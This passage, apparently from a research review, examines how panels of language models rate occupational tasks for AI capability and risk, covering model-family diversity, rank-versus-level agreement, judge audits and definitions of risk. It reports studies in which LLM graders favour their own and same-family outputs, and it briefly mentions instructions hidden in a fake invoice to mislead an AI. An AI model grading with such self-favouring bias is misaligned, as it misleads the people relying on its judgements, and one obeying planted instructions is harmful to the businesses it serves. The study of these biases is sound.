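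| Nova Lite and its successor on the panel, Nova 2 Lite | 0.36 |
| Two current models from different developers | 0.68 |

An older version from the same family appears to add more diversity than a current model from a competitor, but the comparison covers only two families and one pair of current models. The correlations are also between role averages, which vary much less than scores for individual tasks, so small changes in scoring can reorder the roles. This affects all three rows and helps explain why 0.68 is lower than the average rank correlation of 0.76 among the eight current models on individual tasks.

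The bigger problem is that older models may disagree with newer ones because their information is out of date. The prompt is about what current AI systems can do, and a model trained in 2024 has little information about the systems of 2026. The older versions scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average, as we would expect if their scores reflected weaker systems. To the extent that this explains the gap, the older Llama's scores describe the AI of an earlier date. They can help show how much the results depend on the date, but averaging them with the others would make an index of current capability less up to date.

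By contrast, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) found little difference between developers' models in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. After piloting seven models on 1,000 tasks, they chose Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate US occupations. The three models' task scores correlate with each other at 0.87 to 0.91, while two runs of the same model on the same tasks correlate at 0.83 to 0.98. These ranges overlap, so in some cases a different developer's model agreed with the first about as well as a rerun did.

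The study's design probably contributes to this. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone split every task into smaller pieces and estimated each piece's share of the time. Three models, each from a different developer, then rated the same 99,157 pieces, and the study weighted their ratings by Haiku's time shares. This makes the models' judgements easier to compare, but it also removes a source of disagreement. If Haiku left out a difficult part of a task or gave it too little time, the mistake affects all three scores equally.

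Ledingham and colleagues' panel has the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the tasks from each job advert, and the other seven models scored Sonnet's list. In a comparison on 200 adverts, Sonnet found an average of 12 tasks per advert, while a human reviewer found 8. Having a second model, from another developer, extract tasks would probably add more to the panel than having a ninth model score them.

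### When models judge their own family

Models that grade text tend to favour text they wrote themselves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often distinguish their own text from text by people or other models. When they trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more.

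A model's preference for its own answers can extend to answers from other models in its family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' grades with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers. It used the human ratings to allow for quality, since a model that gives itself high grades may have written better answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers and those from other models in their families, though not every judge did. Goel and colleagues found a related pattern that doesn't depend on who developed the models. Judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

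Shared bias within a model family is a serious problem when a model grades an actual output. If Claude writes a prescription that contains an error and another Claude model checks it, the checker may share the misconception that caused the error and may also be lenient about the style. Two judges from the writer's family could agree and both be wrong, so at least one judge should come from a different family.

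These findings don't apply directly to task ratings, because a model rating a task statement has no AI output to favour. Models might still overrate the abilities of their own developer's products, but the studies of task ratings don't test this. In Dominski and colleagues' data, for example, the most recent stage of AI, agents, gets its highest scores from the Claude model and its lowest from the GPT model. The stage descriptions list example systems, but each model rates the stage as a whole, so the gap can't show whether either model favours its own family. A better test would name a single product in the prompt, change only the developer's name, and see whether the ratings shift.

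A model's preference for its own output could also affect results through the steps around the rating. Haiku rates pieces of work that it wrote, and may find its own wording easier to interpret. In Chawla and colleagues' human review, GPT-4o-mini summarised the reasoning of six models, including GPT-5, for the reviewers. Neither study shows that this changed a result, but using a model from another family for these steps would take almost no extra effort.

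### A different view or just a worse one

A low correlation with the rest of the panel can mean that a model's ratings contain information the other ratings lack, or that its ratings are poor. Noise lowers a model's correlation with every other rater, so a model with erratic ratings always appears to add diversity.

Suppose model B makes the same errors as model A, plus random errors of its own with the same variance. B then adds only noise, even though its errors correlate with A's at 0.71, which looks like moderate diversity. If A's error variance is 1, the average of the two has an error variance of 1.25, so the panel is worse than A alone.

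More generally, we can work out how inaccurate a second rater may be before it does harm. If its errors are *r* times as large as the first rater's, the equal-weight average beats the first rater alone only when

r² + 2ρr < 3

| Error correlation with the first rater | The second rater helps if its errors are less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times as large |
| 0.4 | 1.38 times as large |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times as large |

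A model closely related to a good one therefore has to be nearly as good to be worth including, whereas a model with independent errors can be considerably worse. This is the best argument for caution about small or outdated versions from the same family, since their errors may be both larger and highly correlated with those of the better model.

Rerunning a model helps distinguish noise in its ratings from stable disagreement with other models. If the average of five runs agrees with the panel much better than a single run does, noise caused part of the disagreement. Reruns would help explain the correlation of 0.36 between the older Nova Lite and its successor, which could come from unstable ratings or from a consistent difference in how the two models rate tasks.

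Sonnet and Haiku, the two Anthropic models in the delegability index, are a similar case. They disagreed on nearly a third of tasks, so their ratings were fairly diverse. Some of the disagreement was noise, because Haiku was less consistent between reruns. But random variation of that size wouldn't push Haiku's total so far above Sonnet's, so the models must also apply the rubric differently.

A researcher can't tell from reruns whether a stable difference is an improvement. That requires a set of tasks that experts have rated, so that the researcher can compare the panel's average with the experts' ratings, with and without the candidate model. If including the candidate moves the average closer to the experts' ratings, the model is worth adding, whatever family it comes from.

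The researcher can roughly estimate ρ from the same tasks by subtracting the experts' rating from each model's rating and correlating the remainders. This estimate will usually be too high, because a mistake by the experts appears in every model's remainder. Even if the models' errors were independent, the remainders would correlate at 0.5 if the experts' errors were as large as the models'. The researcher should also report the average remainder, because a correlation ignores constant errors.

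Such a test matters most for a model whose ratings differ most from the rest of the panel's. In Ledingham and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha rises from 0.673 to 0.719 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 is left out. Sonnet may be less accurate than the others, or it may be the only model that rated certain tasks correctly. It also extracted and scored the tasks in one step, while the others received a finished list. Ledingham and colleagues kept Sonnet on the panel, which was the right decision without evidence that its ratings were worse.

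Some disagreement is useful even when nobody can say which model is right. On the tasks where the eight models disagreed most, which were mostly clerical, about half gave scores near zero and the rest gave high ones. Their reasons showed that they had interpreted the rubric differently, usually disagreeing about whether the work needed a person to be physically present. If all the models had chosen the same interpretation, the ambiguity would have stayed hidden.

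### Choosing the members

The claim by Chawla and colleagues is too strong for task ratings. Versions from one family can differ as much as models from different developers, and in the Civil Service data they differed more. Taking one model from each developer, as Chawla and colleagues do, is still a good starting point. It protects against errors specific to one developer at no extra cost, and evidence from questions with known answers suggests that such errors are common.

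After that, a second current model from a developer already on the panel is worth considering. Estimates from Henseke and colleagues' data imply that adding a second OpenAI model, whose errors correlate with the first's at between 0.16 and 0.35, would raise the effective number of raters from 1 to between 1.5 and 1.7, before counting any bias they share. Rerunning the first model would add much less. A model that predates the technology being rated belongs in a separate comparison, where its lower scores can show how quickly the ratings go out of date.

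The evidence on model size is the most limited. Sonnet and Haiku, a large and a small model of the same generation, applied the same rubric quite differently, but in that study Haiku was both noisier and further from the human ratings. Six of the eight models in the Civil Service panel have published sizes, ranging from 14 billion to 744 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But these six also differ in developer and age, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of size. A smaller model from the same family is therefore worth testing against expert ratings before its ratings are given equal weight.

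Even a well-chosen panel probably won't improve much on its best member. The eight Civil Service models had individual correlations of 0.676 to 0.874 with the average ratings of 15 human experts on 71 tasks, and the average of the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.894. That is only 0.02 higher than the best model, but 0.22 higher than the worst, and the researchers could not have known which model was best without the experts. For most projects, avoiding a bad choice of model is a stronger reason to use several developers than the small gain in accuracy.

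The developer's name is also an imperfect guide to how closely two models are related. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on text from its own R1. These models could share errors with all three families. A researcher who put one on a panel with Qwen and Llama would count three developers but might have fewer than three independent opinions. Model documentation sometimes reveals this ancestry and is worth checking before treating agreement between two developers' models as confirmation.

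## If raters agree on the order of tasks, do they agree on the amounts?

Most evidence that language models agree about tasks is about *rank*, a task's place in the order. Published headlines usually report *level*, which is the score itself or a share computed from it, such as the percentage of jobs above a cut-off. Raters can agree closely on rank and still produce shares that are tens of percentage points apart.

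### Why the order leaves the amounts open

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries written by AI. The worker scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A language model scores the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. But the worker rates three of the summaries as usable without edits, and the model rates none that high.

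The table adds an invented panel whose average scores have the same order and the same mean as the worker's.

| | Scores | Mean | Share at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 60% |
| Model | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0% |
| Invented panel | 6.0, 6.4, 6.8, 6.9, 8.9 | 7 | 20% |

The model's scores are the worker's minus 4. Adding a constant *c* to every score leaves the ranks alone and has the same effect on a share as moving the cut-off the other way:

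share with (score + c) ≥ cut-off = share with score ≥ (cut-off − c)

With *c* = −4, a pass mark of 7 for the model is equivalent to a pass mark of 11 for the worker, which no summary can reach on a nine-point scale. In general, the share changes by the proportion of scores that lie between the original pass mark and the equivalent one. The panel shows that matching the mean isn't enough to match the share either, because the share also depends on how the scores are spread around the pass mark.

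Lyu and Thompson also prove that agreement on the order of outputs within each task doesn't determine the order of the tasks. Multiplying one task's scores by a positive number and adding a constant keeps its outputs in order, but can give the task any mean. If a rater does this differently for each task, the means can come out in any order. A nine-point scale limits these shifts, but in real ratings Lyu and Thompson still found more than 7,000 pairs of tasks where a model ordered each task's outputs as the worker did, yet scored one task at least 0.6 points too high on average and the other at least 0.6 points too low.

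The same problem can arise when models rate task statements. Two raters could agree on the order of the tasks within every occupation and still disagree about which occupation is more exposed.

### How far the headline figures differ

The nine models used by Henseke and colleagues rank the work similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair. Their average scores for jobs don't look dramatically different either, ranging from 0.29 to 0.46. But the share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

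The shares differ so much because 0.5 is above every model's average, and a small shift in the average moves many jobs across that threshold. If job scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 2% of jobs would score above 0.5 with a mean of 0.29, and about 34% with a mean of 0.46. That standard deviation is close to the 0.105 that Henseke and colleagues report for one of the models. A gap of 0.17 between two averages is therefore enough to produce most of the spread in shares.

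Changing the wording of the rubric can produce a similar spread. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The order changed much less. Their main text gives a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions, although an appendix table gives 0.80. Because of results like these, they use each job's percentile instead of its score in their analyses of pay and job adverts.

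The delegability index of Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño has a similar gap between its two models. Sonnet rates 35.3% of the world's task time as at least partly delegable and Haiku rates 51.4%, even though their ratings have a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77. When one model rates a task L1 and the other rates it L2, kappa barely falls, but the task counts towards only one model's delegable share.

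The index takes the lower level when the models disagree. This removes 16.2 percentage points from Haiku's figure but almost nothing from Sonnet's, so the published 35.2% is nearly the same as Sonnet's own figure. That pattern is close to what we would see if the models ranked the tasks in the same order but Haiku had a lower threshold for L2.

People rated 300 of the tasks and put 45.7% of them at L2 or above, while the combined model ratings put 36.7% of the same tasks there. The difference was even larger for full delegation (L3): people gave L3 to 50 tasks, and the combined ratings gave L2 to 42 of those 50. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's other headline finding, that only 2.5% of task time is fully delegable, therefore depends heavily on how a rater interprets the top level of the rubric. The weighted kappa of 0.85 between the human and combined model ratings does not reveal this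 dependence.

Other projects report spreads of similar size with the 2023 rubric. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found the 3.6-fold difference in average exposure mentioned earlier. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, written by one of the three for IZA World of Labor, reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Agreement on the labels was as low as 57%, so the models probably differed in which tasks they rated as exposed as well as in the overall level of exposure.

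Raters sometimes give similar amounts. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Three models scored the tasks of 894 occupations, and each gave a zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of the tasks. A zero may be easier to apply consistently than a cut-off in the middle of a scale. The similar totals would be stronger evidence of agreement if the models also gave zeros to the same tasks.

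Human raters can differ in strictness too, but trained ones may differ much less than models do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited models that grade essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, an average of 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower than the graders did. On other sets of essays, the average scores of two trained people differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Each model's strictness also varied with the quality of the essay, so adding one constant to its scores would not fully correct them.

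### An audit of 33 judges

Lyu and Thompson provide the most detailed comparison in this field of agreement on order and agreement on level. Their main test uses 4,501 ratings from a survey in which US workers graded AI outputs for tasks based on O*NET. They compared the workers with 33 *judges*, each a language model or combination of models with a particular prompt and settings. Most of the judges are versions of one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, so their results are not 33 independent tests.

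To measure ordering, they took every pair of outputs for the same task that had different scores from the workers:

pair accuracy = (pairs in the workers' order + half of the judge's ties) ÷ all such pairs

Guessing would give 0.5. All 33 judges did better than that, and 25 reached at least 0.60. The best, a version of Qwen trained on other worker ratings from the survey, reached 0.658.

Lyu and Thompson came close with a much simpler method, a regression on the words in each output that gave more weight to words rare in other outputs. Its pair accuracy was 0.643, even though it was not given the task or the occupation. However, it was trained on 36,649 worker ratings, while most of the judges had no examples or only a few. It may also have learned to recognise which AI system wrote an output, since the same systems appear in the training and test data. Even so, its result makes a pair accuracy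 of 0.65 weak evidence that a judge understands the work. A regression on only the length and position of each output reached 0.592, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7.

The levels differ far more than the pair accuracies. The workers' scores averaged 6.97 and passed 61.1% of the outputs.

| Grader | Pair accuracy | Average difference from workers | Share at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
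| Word regression | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Trained Qwen, several outputs at once | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one output at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Trained Qwen, one output at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |

Opus and the trained Qwen that saw one output at a time have nearly the same pair accuracy, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart. GPT-OSS's average is the closest to the workers' average, but it passes 17.3 percentage points more outputs than they do because its scores cluster near the pass mark. Llama gave almost every output an 8, so it ordered only 5.1% of the pairs. Twenty-nine judges gave lower average scores than the workers, and four gave higher ones.

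Only one worker rated each output, so the audit can't show whether Opus was too strict or the workers were too generous. But the spread between judges doesn't depend on the workers being right. All the judges in the table graded the same outputs by the same pass mark, so 3.0% and 97.9% cannot both be close to the true share.

A researcher who chooses a judge by its ordering may therefore get a poor estimate of the share. Lyu and Thompson split the test tasks in half at random 1,000 times, chose a judge on one half and checked it on the other:

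| How they chose the judge | Average error in the share of acceptable outputs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pair accuracy | 10.5 points | 0.657 |
| Smallest difference in average score | 17.3 points | 0.546 |
| Smallest error in the share itself | 5.8 points | 0.639 |

Choosing by the share nearly halved the error and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Lyu and Thompson had already examined all the judges on these tasks, so we can't infer from the experiment how well the method would work on a new set of judges. They also found that calibrating scores against worker ratings removed the average differences, but the judges still predicted individual ratings poorly.

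### From outputs to occupations

The differences in level also affect conclusions about occupations. The workers rated a majority of the sampled outputs acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Opus did so in only one. GPT-OSS disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations, about the same as the 31.3% for a rule that called every occupation acceptable.

The audit's most surprising result came when Lyu and Thompson showed the trained Qwen model all the outputs for a task together, instead of one at a time, along with an example of how a worker had scored other outputs. The model ordered individual outputs better, but its averages for tasks and occupations agreed less with the workers' averages.

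| Correlation with the workers | One output at a time | All outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| Individual outputs | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| Task averages | 0.215 | 0.096 |
| Occupation averages | 0.254 | 0.087 |

The new prompt's instruction to "rate each relative to the others" may explain this. Suppose three outputs for one task deserve 7, 8 and 9, and three for another deserve 2, 3 and 4. A judge that only compares outputs within a task might give 4, 6 and 8 to both sets. It would order the outputs within each task correctly, but both tasks would average 6, hiding the large difference between them. The trained Qwen's scores moved in this direction, with differences between occupations accounting for 20.7% of the variance under the first format and 7.8% under the second.

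Lyu and Thompson repeated the comparison on 4,646 ratings of other tasks by other workers. All three changes were as large as they had required in advance, so the reversal is unlikely to be a fluke of the first sample. It may still be specific to this model. When they changed the format in the same way for four models that had no such training, the ordering improved each time without a clear change in the occupation averages. The trained model had learned from outputs shown one at a time, so the second format was also unfamiliar to it. The change combined the grouping, the worked example and a shorter answer form, so the audit can't show which of them caused the decline.

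The correlations for occupations should also be judged against a maximum well below 1. When Lyu and Thompson split the workers in each occupation into two random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at only 0.049. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full averages have a reliability of 0.093, which on the usual assumptions limits even a perfect judge to a correlation of about √0.093, or 0.30. The first format's 0.254 is close to that limit, and the second's 0.087 is well below it. But averages this noisy are a poor basis for deciding which occupations AI serves best, whoever does the grading. The typical occupation in the test had just two task examples, so the averages partly reflect which examples were sampled.

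All of these figures come from grading finished outputs. A model that grades a case summary strictly may not be strict when it predicts whether AI could help with case summaries in general, so Opus's 3.0% is not evidence of how Opus would score O*NET tasks. The problem with relative scoring is more likely to affect those scores too. A researcher who sends a model all of an occupation's tasks in one call, to save money, could get a better order within the occupation but lose some of the difference between occupations. The researcher could not detect this loss by checking whether raters agree on the order of tasks within occupations.

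### Which uses need ranks and which need levels

Whether any of this matters depends on what a study does with the scores.

| Published use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing pay trends in more and less exposed British jobs (Henseke and colleagues) | Rank of jobs |
| Comparing outcomes where exposure rose more and less (Dominski and colleagues) | Mainly the rank of the increases |
| Share of US workers with at least half their tasks exposed (Eloundou and colleagues) | Level |
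| Share of world task time that agents could take over (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño) | Level |
| Share of AI outputs that are usable without edits (Lyu and Thompson) | Level |
| Number of high-risk tasks, and reward minus risk (Chawla and colleagues) | Level, with comparable scales for the subtraction |

The pay analysis shows that ranks can give similar results across models even when the amounts differ. Henseke and colleagues estimate that, after 2022, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by between 1.8% and 2.2% relative to pay in less exposed ones, depending on the model. The same models' ratings put the share of highly exposed jobs anywhere from almost none to 38%. Ranks don't always give consistent results, though, since the estimates for job adverts varied a great deal between models even with percentiles.

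Models also agree less on the ranks of single occupations than on those of broad groups. Every model places the three least exposed of 78 British occupations among its lowest eight. Media professionals rank third for exposure on average, but anywhere from 1st to 15th depending on the model. A government could use these ranks to separate office work from building work, but the occupations in a published "top three" would depend on the model it used.

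Some studies that seem to need only ranks need more. Dominski and colleagues score occupations at four stages of AI progress and relate employment outcomes to the *increase* in exposure. They argue that differences in level matter less for this purpose. Differences that stay constant across stages do cancel out, but raters can agree on the ranking at every stage and still disagree about which occupation's exposure increased more, as an invented example shows.

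| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | from 10 to 40 (+30) | from 10 to 25 (+15) |
| Editors | from 30 to 50 (+20) | from 30 to 60 (+30) |

Both models rate editors as more exposed than bookkeepers at both stages, but they differ on whose exposure rose more. So the close agreement on task scores among Dominski and colleagues' three models doesn't show that their increases also agree, particularly as the models differ most on how much the agent stage adds. Correlating the models' increases would test that.

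Differences in scale also affect regressions on raw scores. If one model's scores are all half as large as another's, the estimated effect of one point of exposure is twice as large with that model's scores, even though the jobs are the same. Yin and colleagues compared how outcomes changed over time in more and less exposed groups, and the size of their estimates for individuals varied 2.4-fold between models. Their estimate for counties was significantly negative with one model and positive but insignificant with another. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot reverse an estimate's sign, so the models behind the county estimates must also have differed in the order or spacing of their scores.

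Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that 48.7% of employment in high-income countries is in delegable tasks, against 22.5% in low-income countries. The finding that richer countries have more delegable work depends only on the order of the countries. It would probably still hold if Haiku replaced Sonnet as the rater, because both models rate physical work as hard to delegate. The size of the gap, 26 percentage points, depends on the levels and might change. A ministry deciding how many training places to fund would need the levels, but one deciding which occupations to help first could start from the ranks.

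A study that publishes levels should report statistics that are sensitive to them. Rank correlation isn't, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) illustrates with scores for 756 groups of occupations. Calibrating the scores raised their ordinary (Pearson) correlation with observed use of Anthropic's AI from 0.662 to 0.686, but raised the rank correlation only from 0.700 to 0.702. Pearson correlation isn't sufficient either, because it ignores any constant difference between raters. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore also reports the average size of its model judge's errors in grade points, and kappa for whether an answer passes or fails.

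Decisions about risk nearly always depend on the level of a score as well as the order, because someone has to act when a score crosses a threshold. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), on comparing the safety of language models, measures how often smaller judges give "low" or "pass" to cases that the largest judge rated critical or high. The smallest judge did this in 44% of such cases, and two larger ones did it in about 10%. When rerun, the largest judge differed from its own earlier ratings in 4%. Because the reference is the largest judge's ratings, these rates measure consistency, not accuracy. But if a company used the smallest judge to decide which cases a person should review, nearly half of those the largest judge rated critical or high would go unreviewed, however well the two judges agreed on the order.

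## Is risk harder to rate than capability?

In the most direct comparison so far, *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), experts and language models ranked work activities much more alike for capability than for risk. The rank correlation between experts and models was 0.876 for what AI can do, but 0.526 to 0.569 for how bad a failure would be. Risk may be harder to judge, but "risk" can also refer to several quantities, and two raters who disagree about it may not be rating the same one.

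### What goes into a risk score

Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers' invoices. A rater might consider how often the AI would enter a wrong amount, how much a wrong payment would cost, or whether the accounts clerk would notice before the money left. The rater might also think of a fraudster who hides instructions to the AI in a fake invoice, or ask who would have to cover the loss.

The first three considerations multiply:

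expected harm = probability of an error × probability that nobody catches it × cost of the error

If the AI gets 2% of invoices wrong, the clerk misses a tenth of the errors, and each missed error costs $500, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 = $1 per invoice. The expected harm is also $1 per invoice if the AI gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong, the clerk still misses a tenth of the errors, and each missed error costs $100,000. A rater would call the first system riskier when picturing a typical week but the second when picturing the worst week.

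Misuse doesn't fit the formula well. Fraudsters look for the cases where the AI fails, so its average error rate is a poor predictor of how often they would succeed. Liability mainly changes who pays for the harm, but a manager who could be sued may care about that most.

Published definitions of risk combine probability and severity in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and metrics, defines risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the expected severity. The rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) scores an agent's actions from 0 to 3, where 3 is safest. It gives a 1 to actions with either likely mild harm or possible severe harm, so two raters who both give a 1 may expect quite different outcomes.

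### Two definitions applied to one task

Chawla and colleagues count only the harm that AI adds to an expert's work. Gao and Huang instead ask how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed:

| Score | Consequence of failure in Gao and Huang's prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | None that matters, such as typos in a draft |
| 2 | Minor, such as an incorrect internal e-mail |
| 3 | Moderate, such as losing one client |
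| 4 | Severe, such as legal action or a major safety incident |
| 5 | Fatal, such as danger to life, loss of a licence or bankruptcy |

This scale leaves out how likely the failure is and whether anyone checks the work.

The two definitions can give very different scores for the network administrators' task of backing up data and recovering from disasters. Gao and Huang's scale rates the consequence of failure. A company that permanently lost its records might go bankrupt, so a 5 would be reasonable however the administrator uses AI. Chawla and colleagues' scale rates the harm that AI adds, which may be much smaller because an administrator working alone can lose the records too. A 1 or 2 would be reasonable on that scale if the administrator reads every command that the AI suggests. The added risk might deserve a 4 if an agent runs the backups overnight and the administrator only glances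 at the log.

This task was also the most disputed case in Chawla and colleagues' human review. Their six reviewers approved more than 90% of the risk scores overall, but some thought the models' average of 3.17 was too low for this task. Chawla and colleagues attribute the dispute to different views of how involved the AI would be. The six models had also disagreed about this. The reviewers and the models could therefore have agreed on how bad losing a backup is and still given different scores.

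### Four models and 31 experts

Gao and Huang had four open models score all 2,087 Detailed Work Activities for capability, from 0 to 3, and for risk, from 1 to 5. The models were Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B. The team compressed all four to run on two consumer graphics cards.

The team chose 100 activities for the human ratings according to how much the models' risk scores varied. The raters were 11 technology experts and 20 people from management, law, ethics and human resources (called managers here). The table shows the average risk scores.

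| Models' risk scores | Activities | Models | Technology experts | Managers | Managers minus models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 49 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 | −0.15 |
| One model a point away | 17 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 | +0.14 |
| More disagreement | 34 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 | +0.35 |

Gao and Huang call the last group "severe divergence", but the name is too strong for some of it. Their cut-off is a variance of 0.33, which results when two models give a 3 and the other two give a 4.

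The correlations for capability and risk can't be compared fairly either. The team selected the activities by disagreement about risk, not capability, which lowers the correlation for risk if disputed activities are more common in the sample than in the full list. The managers also had a briefing on current AI before rating the activities. It covered agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and the capability scale defines its level 2 in almost the same terms. Gao and Huang describe no such preparation for the risk scale.

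These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.876 (or 0.828, the figure in a later passage) and about 0.55. Gao and Huang don't report how well the experts agreed. But if all 20 managers rated every activity, their average should be fairly stable, so noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Is the gap a premium for liability?

Gao and Huang call the 0.35 in the last row an "institutional premium", the extra risk that people see because they, unlike a model, can be sued or ruined when something fails. Their statistical tests suggest that the gap on the disputed activities is unlikely to be due to chance. In interviews, the managers described levels 1 to 3 as degrees of trouble, but litigation and death as different in kind. The interviews are the best evidence for the liability explanation, because the tests show only that the scores differ.

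The gap almost disappears over the whole sample. Weighting the three groups by size gives

(49 × −0.15 + 17 × 0.14 + 34 × 0.35) ÷ 100 = 0.07

The managers are only 0.07 points above the models overall, and the technology experts are 0.03 below them. If liability made managers more cautious, the effect should also appear on activities where the models agree, since these have the highest average risk and probably include many that could end in injury or a lawsuit. But the managers scored these activities lower than the models did. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when all four models give a 5, the experts can only match it or go lower.

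Comparing the managers with the technology experts is a better test of the effect of liability, because both groups are people using the same scale. The managers scored the three groups of activities 0.03, 0.15 and 0.17 points higher, or 0.10 on average. This would be consistent with responsibility raising scores slightly. But the two panels may differ in other ways, and about half of the 0.35 also appears among the technology experts.

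How people use the scale could explain much of the pattern. The models' averages for the three groups span 1.29 points, compared with 0.79 for the managers and 0.93 for the technology experts. Raters who avoid the ends of a scale will score dangerous activities lower than the models do and mild ones higher, whatever they think about liability. Gao and Huang warn that the human and model scales are not equivalent and that subtracting one average from the other is flawed, yet they still interpret the 0.35 difference.

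The models may also have missed some dangers. All four date from 2024 and were small for that time, and compression can make a model less accurate. Suppose an activity deserves a 4, three models give it a 4, and the fourth misses the danger and gives it a 1. The average falls to 3.25, and the disagreement puts the activity in the disputed group. If the models missed dangers more often than they exaggerated them, the experts would give higher ratings than the models in that group even if no expert cared about liability.

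An easy way to test this explanation is to have larger, current models score the same 100 activities. To test for a liability premium, the researchers could tell half the managers that they would be held personally responsible for a failure, tell the other half that someone else would, and compare the scores.

### How one point becomes a veto

Gao and Huang use the scores to estimate how far AI could automate each activity. They average the four models' ratings, round the averages to whole numbers and look up an automation index:

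| Capability | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the model alone can do it | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2, it needs tools such as web search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1, it needs custom links to other systems | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, it needs a human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A risk rating of 4 caps the index at 0.3, and a rating of 5 rules out automation. Each task's index is the lowest among its activities, on the reasoning that a single step AI cannot do safely keeps a human involved in the whole task. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' indices, weighted by importance.

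One model changing one risk rating by one point can move an occupation into a lower exposure category. In an invented occupation with ten equally important tasks, every activity has a capability of 3 and a risk of 3, so the occupation scores 0.70. One activity belongs to three of the tasks, and its risk ratings are 3, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.25 and round to 3. If one of the models that gave a 3 gives a 4 instead, the average is 3.5, which rounds to 4, and the index for the activity and its three tasks drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The occupation's score becomes (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.58, which is below the 0.60 threshold Gao and Huang set for "high exposure".

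The minimum rule makes such errors larger. If each of the three tasks had four activities and the rule averaged them, the occupation would score 0.67. The minimum rule also makes errors less likely to cancel, because overrating the risk of any one activity can lower a task's index, whereas underrating a risk raises the index only if no other activity keeps it low. An error elsewhere on the scale may have no effect, since risks of 1 and 2 give the same index.

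Gao and Huang chose not to raise the models' risk scores to match the managers', because the cap already penalises liability and they didn't want to count it twice. But the risk scale in the prompt mentions legal action at level 4 and loss of a licence at level 5, and the capability scale gives a 0 to activities that involve critical legal decisions. Liability can therefore lower the index through the capability score, the risk score and the cap.

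The team tested the rule by making it looser and stricter, and the ranking of occupations barely changed, correlating at 0.99 and 0.98 with the original. But all three versions use the same risk ratings, so the test can't show what happens if those ratings are wrong. It is also a weak check on the published shares, such as the 4.4% of occupations with high exposure, because those depend on the level of the scores.

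The index also doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title, that risk rather than capability limits automation. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score 0, but dishwashers more likely score 0 because their work is physical than because it is risky. Recomputing the index with every risk set to 1 would show how much of the limit comes from risk. The looser version doesn't show this, because it relaxes the penalties without removing them.

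### Labelling tasks for cyber risk

A narrower definition should make risk easier to rate. In *Towards Automatic Identification of Task-Based Cyber Risk*, Bolger, Cherupalli and colleagues (2026) asked only whether an O*NET task carries cyber risk, regardless of whether anyone uses AI for it. Under their final definition, a task carries cyber risk if it involves sensitive or valuable data or systems, if it could fail because someone compromised them, or if attackers could target it directly.

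Three cybersecurity professionals labelled a new random sample of tasks in each of five rounds, and the team revised the definition between rounds. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

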